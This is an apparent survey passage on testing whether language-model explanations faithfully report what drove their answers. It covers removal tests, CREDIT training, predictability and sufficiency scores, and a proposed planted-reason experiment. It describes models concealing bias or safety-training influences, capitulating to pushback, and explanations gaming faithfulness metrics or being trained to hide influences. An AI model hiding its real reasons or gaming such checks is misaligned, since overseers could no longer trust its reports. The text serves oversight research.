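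Differences in how often models switch answers can also mislead. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that after pushback on a correct answer, two small models switched to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases. After the same pushback on a wrong answer, they switched to the correct one in only 12.5 and 14.0 percent. The scoring probably explains some of this gap, since any wrong answer counted as a failure but only one answer counted as a recovery.

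A model can even favour correct answers for reasons unrelated to its first answer. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, giving up correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work. Sonnet's changes came mainly from replies in which the objection prompted it to work through the problem again, and the new calculation contained the reasons for the new answer.

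## Tests that could separate reasons from influence

The both-sides check still measures how a model reacts to arguments in its prompt. Other tests keep both the explanation and its contradiction out of the target model's prompt. The experimenter changes the question or examines the model's internal activity, then compares the results with the explanation's claims. An explanation can't pass such a test by persuading the target model, because the target model never reads it. An optimizer could still find other ways to score well, which vary by test.

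### Comparing cited concepts with influential ones

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations usually cited the candidates' skills or ages and never mentioned gender.

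To do this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write new versions that removed a concept or changed its value. The target model answered each version 50 times. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between how much changing a concept shifted the answer probabilities and how often the model credited that concept in its explanations. Because most questions contain only a few concepts, they used a statistical model to pool information from similar concepts in other questions.

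In one question, a low-income man at a bake sale asked for help with measurements while a rich man double-checked the oven temperature. When asked which man is generally incompetent, GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | Share of explanations that credited it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
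| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

In its explanations, GPT-4o cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, the model often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous as before. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered its safety training. That may be good behaviour, but the explanations left it out, and the question's faithfulness score was −0.34. The contradiction score might not have revealed this omission. A statement that the men's actions clearly show who is incompetent could easily have changed the answer, which would have given the explanation a high score.

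Across 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty is large (GPT-3.5's 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00). A higher score does not necessarily mean safer explanations. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training.

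In the invented loan example, deleting the postcode had a much larger effect than deleting income, so a search that rewarded this kind of match would favour explanations that credit the postcode. That includes an explanation that presents the postcode as evidence that the applicant lives near a branch. The overseer would learn which item mattered but still be misled about why. The method also doesn't test explanations on concepts that GPT-4o leaves off the list, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated. It cannot delete a fact that the model learned in training, which was the original reason for using contradictions.

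Removal tests need controls for much the same reasons as contradictions do. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a single comma can change its output. It criticizes faithfulness tests for rarely measuring this sensitivity separately. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences were one way to measure it, and comparing different kinds of removal is another. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranked the features behind their decisions. The scores fell similarly with stated rank whether the experimenters blanked a feature or substituted a contrasting one. Stronger interventions gave higher scores overall, so a score means little without a description of the change that produced it.

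### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be *incomplete*, meaning that it omits something that influenced the answer, or *unsound*, meaning that it cites something that did not. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, address incompleteness by changing the answer to fit the explanation:

1. The target model answers the question and explains its answer.
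2. A second model lists the concepts in the question and deletes those the explanation does not credit.
3. The target model answers the shortened question in a new session, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

If the bank's model explained an approval by citing only income, this procedure would delete the postcode and ask the model to decide again. The new decision could not depend on the postcode, but it might depend on a street address that reveals the same information.

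They first tested the method on factual questions that included a hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options. The first measure uses all 2,000 questions, and the rest use only those on which the hint had changed the model's answer.

| Measure and model | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore the user's opinion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that credit an influential hint, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
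| Same, Gemma-4-12B | 0.120 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Match between cited and influential concepts, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Same, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Gain in predicting other answers, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| Same, Gemma-4-12B | −0.190 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are guaranteed, because the measure counts only answers that the hint changed, and the method deletes every hint that the first explanation did not credit. The only influential hints left are those the model had already credited. Luo, Nahian and colleagues acknowledge and prove this. The result is still a useful warning about optimization, because a reader who knew only the score might conclude that the models had become much better at reporting influences.

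The other measures are more informative because the method does not guarantee them. Their improvement suggests that deletion brings answers and explanations closer together. The results were weaker on questions about social bias, where the match between cited and influential concepts rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Qwen3.5-9B's explanations cited different concepts each time it answered, so each run deleted different concepts and exposed new hidden influences.

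A model could defeat this method by citing everything, which would leave the second model nothing to delete. The explanation would then be complete even if it revealed little. Deletion does nothing about unsound explanations, so Luo, Nahian and colleagues combined it with a technique that splits a question into parts and answers each separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, the combination reduced the number of unsound concepts from 25 to 12.

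The bigger limitation for an overseer is that the method doesn't reveal whether the postcode affected the original decision. It replaces that decision with a new one, which it can stop the postcode from affecting.

### Training models to report what changed their answers

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, created training labels by removing information from prompts. They asked a model questions along with outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. If the model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked four more times. They labeled the information influential if the model repeated the answer at most once, and non-influential if it did so three or four times. They discarded cases with exactly two. They also labeled information non-influential if the model had not given the suggested answer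 when the information was present.

Each model had to end its response with a line stating which information it had relied on, if any. Zhou and colleagues scored these lines by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on cases where the information was influential and the accuracy on cases where it wasn't. A model that always or never reports relying on the information scores 0.50.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them credited only 1 to 31 percent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

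The training method, called CREDIT, rewrites only the final line of a model's own responses to match the result of the removal test, then trains the model on the corrected responses. The table gives balanced accuracy on users' suggestions.

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that agree with the user, before | Answers that agree with the user, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
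| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns matter most because a simple rule does well on the others. A model could say the suggestion influenced it whenever its answer matches the suggestion. This requires no self-knowledge and scores 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers, because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. When every answer agrees with the user, the rule scores exactly 0.50, so the trained models must have learned more than that.

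Several controls support this. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. Its accuracy on the questions themselves barely changed. Zhou and colleagues also recomputed the labels from nearly every model's own answers, including those of the trained models, which avoids the outdated labels in the training by Cheah and colleagues.

The skill transferred only partly. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on information in a question's metadata, which it had not trained on, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting the output of tools, from 0.72 to 0.53. Teaching a model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning did not lead it to do so in the final line, which the user reads. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50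 in that line.

Zhou and colleagues caution that, in their labels, "Influence measures dependence, not internal reliance". If a model would have given the same answer without a suggestion, the suggestion counts as non-influential, even if the model used it. This is the overdetermination problem again, so if two pieces of information were each sufficient for the answer, CREDIT would train the model to say that it relied on neither. Zhou and colleagues also warn that anyone could use the same labels to teach a model to conceal its influences, since the labels identify which influences to hide.

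### Predicting answers to other questions

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. FaithLM's explanation of the loan decision would probably fail this test. An observer who believed stable income was the reason would expect the same decision for an applicant with the same income and a different postcode. But the model would usually refuse that applicant, so the prediction would be wrong however persuasive the explanation was.

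This works only if some of the other applications have a different postcode. To get realistic variation, Mayne and colleagues used records from seven existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They paired each record with others that differed from it in at most two features, making 7,000 pairs. Five models predicted the answers of 18 target models, with and without the explanations.

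Explanations closed between 11.0 and 36.5 percent of the gap between the observers' original accuracy and perfect prediction, depending on the target model. Part of the remaining gap is due to randomness in the target models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, explanations closed 35.6 percent of the gap, while an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have closed 77.8 percent.

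Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the target model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, considered a car that would kill four men if it continued or four women if it swerved. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle was a respectable justification, but it did not describe how the model was choosing. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

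One test of whether the gains came from self-knowledge replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9 percent of the gap, and the substitutes closed 31.7 percent. The other four families also did better with their own explanations than with the substitutes, by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

This advantage is consistent but small compared with the total benefit. An outsider with no access to the target model's thinking could provide around nine-tenths of that benefit. This is encouraging for FaithLM's use of outside explainers, at least on ordinary questions where models probably decide in similar ways. It also means that most of a good prediction score can come from a sensible account of how any competent model would answer.

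Mayne and colleagues argue that their test will last longer than tests based on planted hints. Newer models often ignore such hints, and Anthropic retired a hint-based test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plain suggestions from users still changed frontier models' answers often enough for Zhou and colleagues to study the effect, but a test that doesn't need to fool the model has an obvious advantage.

They also propose training models directly on predictability, which would put this test under optimization pressure too. An explanation could then score well by naming something that correlates with the real reason. If the bank's model relied on the postcode, an explanation citing "local economic conditions" would let observers predict most of its decisions and sound far more acceptable. An explainer could also learn which kinds of changes observers usually see and describe the model accurately only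 for those. Varying the test questions in unexpected ways would make both strategies harder. The student test that Zhao and Daumé used for PEX has a similar weakness, because an explanation can help the student by teaching the task.

### Whether the explanation is enough

Another test is whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) have the target model write new inputs that could have the same explanation. The model then answers these inputs, and a score called SCSuff compares its answers with the original one. If the explanation is sufficient, the answers should be much the same.

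Tests that plant a hint can detect only the influence the experimenter thought of. SCSuff doesn't require guessing the influence in advance, and its results agreed with those of the targeted tests where both applied. The explanations it tested were generally insufficient, and those from larger or more accurate models were little better.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if a model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone from one postcode and refuses everyone else, but its explanation for approvals is stable income. With the same model and explanation, stable income is sufficient in a town where all the applicants who have it live in that postcode, since they all get loans, but insufficient in a town where half of them live elsewhere.

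SCSuff lets the target model choose the inputs, which favours the model and makes the low scores more striking. But an optimizer could exploit this setup. If an explanation repeated most of the question, the model could write only near copies of that question, and their answers would naturally agree. The answers would also agree if the explanation gave away the answer and the model wrote inputs around it. A length limit would reduce the repetition but wouldn't stop an explanation from giving away the answer.

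### Checking explanations against the model's internals

All of these tests treat the model as a box that turns questions into answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used measurements from inside a model to train another copy of it as an explainer. They did this for three kinds of question:

- **Features.** What kinds of text activate a particular pattern in the model's internal activity? The answer might be "city names".
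- **Activation patching.** The model processes "Paris is the capital of", but the experimenter replaces part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". Does the answer change from France, and if so, to what?
- **Input ablation.** Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if a hint were missing, and to what?

Training changed only the explainer, so the target model could not become easier to explain. The table shows how often each explainer's whole answer about Qwen3-8B was correct.

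| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, the model could say almost nothing accurate about these matters. With training, it explained itself better than a different model of similar size could explain it. A trained Llama-3.1-8B also explained its own features at least as well as the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. These results support the idea that an explainer benefits from resembling its target, and they give reason to doubt that a stronger outside explainer is always better.

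Measurements from inside the model are much harder to influence with words. But an explainer trained on them learns to predict the results of a particular procedure, including its errors. The trained explainer's descriptions of features scored slightly higher on an automatic check than the reference descriptions it had learned from, which shows that the references were imperfect. Patching one part of a model at a time can also miss redundant causes. And a finding such as "changing this activity changes France to Italy" is still far from the sort of reason an overseer wants for a loan decision. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, people must always check such reports against more rigorous techniques.

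Internal measurements can also guide an explanation while the model is writing it. Luo, Nahian and colleagues describe Faithfulness Serum, a 2026 method by Alon, Zimerman and Wolf that estimates which parts of the input drove the answer and then makes the model attend to those parts as it explains. This should help prevent omissions if the estimate is right. If an optimizer could choose among many estimation methods, it could pick the one that gave the most acceptable explanation.

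### Grading the tests

Zaman and Srivastava tested which of these measures can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They altered models so that the faithful explanation was known in advance. In their example, two models deny that Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. A measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of explanation pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score. Guessing would give 0.50.

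One of their tasks was counting objects. Asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, an ordinary model should answer two, counting the grape and the kiwifruit. A model altered to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture should also answer two, but it would be counting the countertop and the kiwifruit.

None of the seven measures tested on four tasks with two models was significantly better than guessing in every case. The most reliable one checks whether an answer stays the same when the reasoning before it is reworded. Its diagnosticity ranged from 0.51 to 0.61 and was significantly above the 0.50 expected from guessing in five of eight cases. A measure can also work well on one model but do worse than guessing on another. For example, a measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 for Qwen on fact-checking and 0.28 for Gemma on the same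 task.

Some of the lowest scores are weaker evidence against the measures than they appear. Two measures with yes-or-no outcomes scored close to zero, largely because they often gave both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava used changes in probability for the measure based on dots, its diagnosticity on fact-checking rose from 0.01 to 0.82. FaithLM's experiments counted flips, so they would presumably produce many ties as well. One of the low-scoring measures was also called simulatability, but it measures whether an explanation helps an observer guess the model's answer to the *same* question, so its low score is little evidence against the test by Mayne and colleagues.

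The alterations did not always work. Zaman and Srivastava tested them by checking whether the altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time on analogies that depended on changing well-known capitals, so the explanations labeled faithful for that task may often have been unfaithful.

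### The experiment the contradiction score needs

The contradiction score was not one of the seven measures. Adding it would be easy and worthwhile, but would not show whether the score works in a search. Zaman and Srivastava compared two fixed explanations, whereas a search tries many and returns the one with the best score. A score could rank the right explanation higher in most pairs and still rank a wrong one first among a hundred.

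The experiment that would test this directly needs a model with a known reason:

1. **Plant the reasons.** Train two copies of a model to make loan decisions, one that relies on the postcode and one that relies on the repayment record. Choose applications that both approve. Other pairs of copies should differ in a fact they have learned, as with Berlin and London, because the score probably handles facts better than biases.
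2. **Check that the planting worked.** Edit the postcode and the repayment record separately, and keep only the cases in which each copy responds to its own planted reason and ignores the other's.
3. **Search.** Run the search on each copy with 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts, and record the highest-scoring explanation at each length.
4. **Count.** Have judges who don't know the scores decide whether each winner names the planted reason.

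The check in step 2 is needed because models do not always follow planted rules. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in prompts, such as a rule that a medical note containing the code word "saffron" must count as urgent whatever the symptoms. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 85 to 96 percent of cases overall, but the smallest model almost never did. When a rule required two code words together, two of the larger models followed it less than half the time in one of the test formats. If a model did not follow a rule, an explanation that leaves the rule out might well be correct.

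Varying the length of the search is important, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that each attempt has a 20 percent chance of naming the planted reason, and that any explanation naming it scores 0.5. Another 4 percent of attempts name an unused reason whose contradiction is very persuasive, and these score 0.7. The remaining 76 percent score 0.1. The highest-scoring attempt names the planted reason if at least one attempt names it and none scores 0.7. After n independent attempts, the probability of this is 0.96ⁿ − 0.76ⁿ.

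| Attempts | Average score of the winner | Winners that name the planted reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 2% |

After five attempts, both columns have risen, so someone who stopped there would conclude that the search works well. By 100 attempts, the score is at its highest, but almost all the explanations are wrong. If the right-hand column kept rising instead, that would be strong evidence for the method. Only running the experiment can show which happens with real models.

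FaithLM stops at the first flip, and a version of the experiment should do the same. If attempts are independent, the length of such a search doesn't affect which kind of explanation wins, given that one does. Let q be the chance that an attempt names the planted reason, a the chance that contradicting the planted reason flips the answer, and b the chance that contradicting some other reason does. The share of successful searches that return the planted reason is then

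qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

With q at 0.2, this is 43 percent if a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. It falls to 2 percent if a is 0.05 and b is 0.7, as might happen with a bias like the postcode. If a and b are equal, it is 20 percent, the same as q, so the search has not helped. FaithLM's explainer learns from its failures, so its attempts are not independent. The experiment would show whether that learning helps.

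To make the results easier to interpret, the experimenters could pick one of the explanations at random as a baseline. They could also record whether any of the explanations named the planted reason, which would show whether the explainer failed to produce it or the score failed to select it. Finally, they could choose winners from the same pool by a removal test or by how well the explanations predict other decisions. This would show whether these tests are more reliable than the original score when explanations are selected to do well on them.

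Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Zaman and Srivastava came closest, using models whose real reasons were known, but they did not run the search. Chuang and colleagues did, but on models whose real reasons were unknown. The tools for the experiment all exist, and the small models FaithLM was originally tested on would take little compute to train.

A good result would still leave some doubt, because a planted reason is simpler than most natural ones. Training also may not erase whatever the model relied on before, and a model that uses the old and new reasons together could still pass the check in step 2. A bad result would be easier to interpret, because a search that can't find one planted reason is unlikely to do better with reasons that nobody knows.
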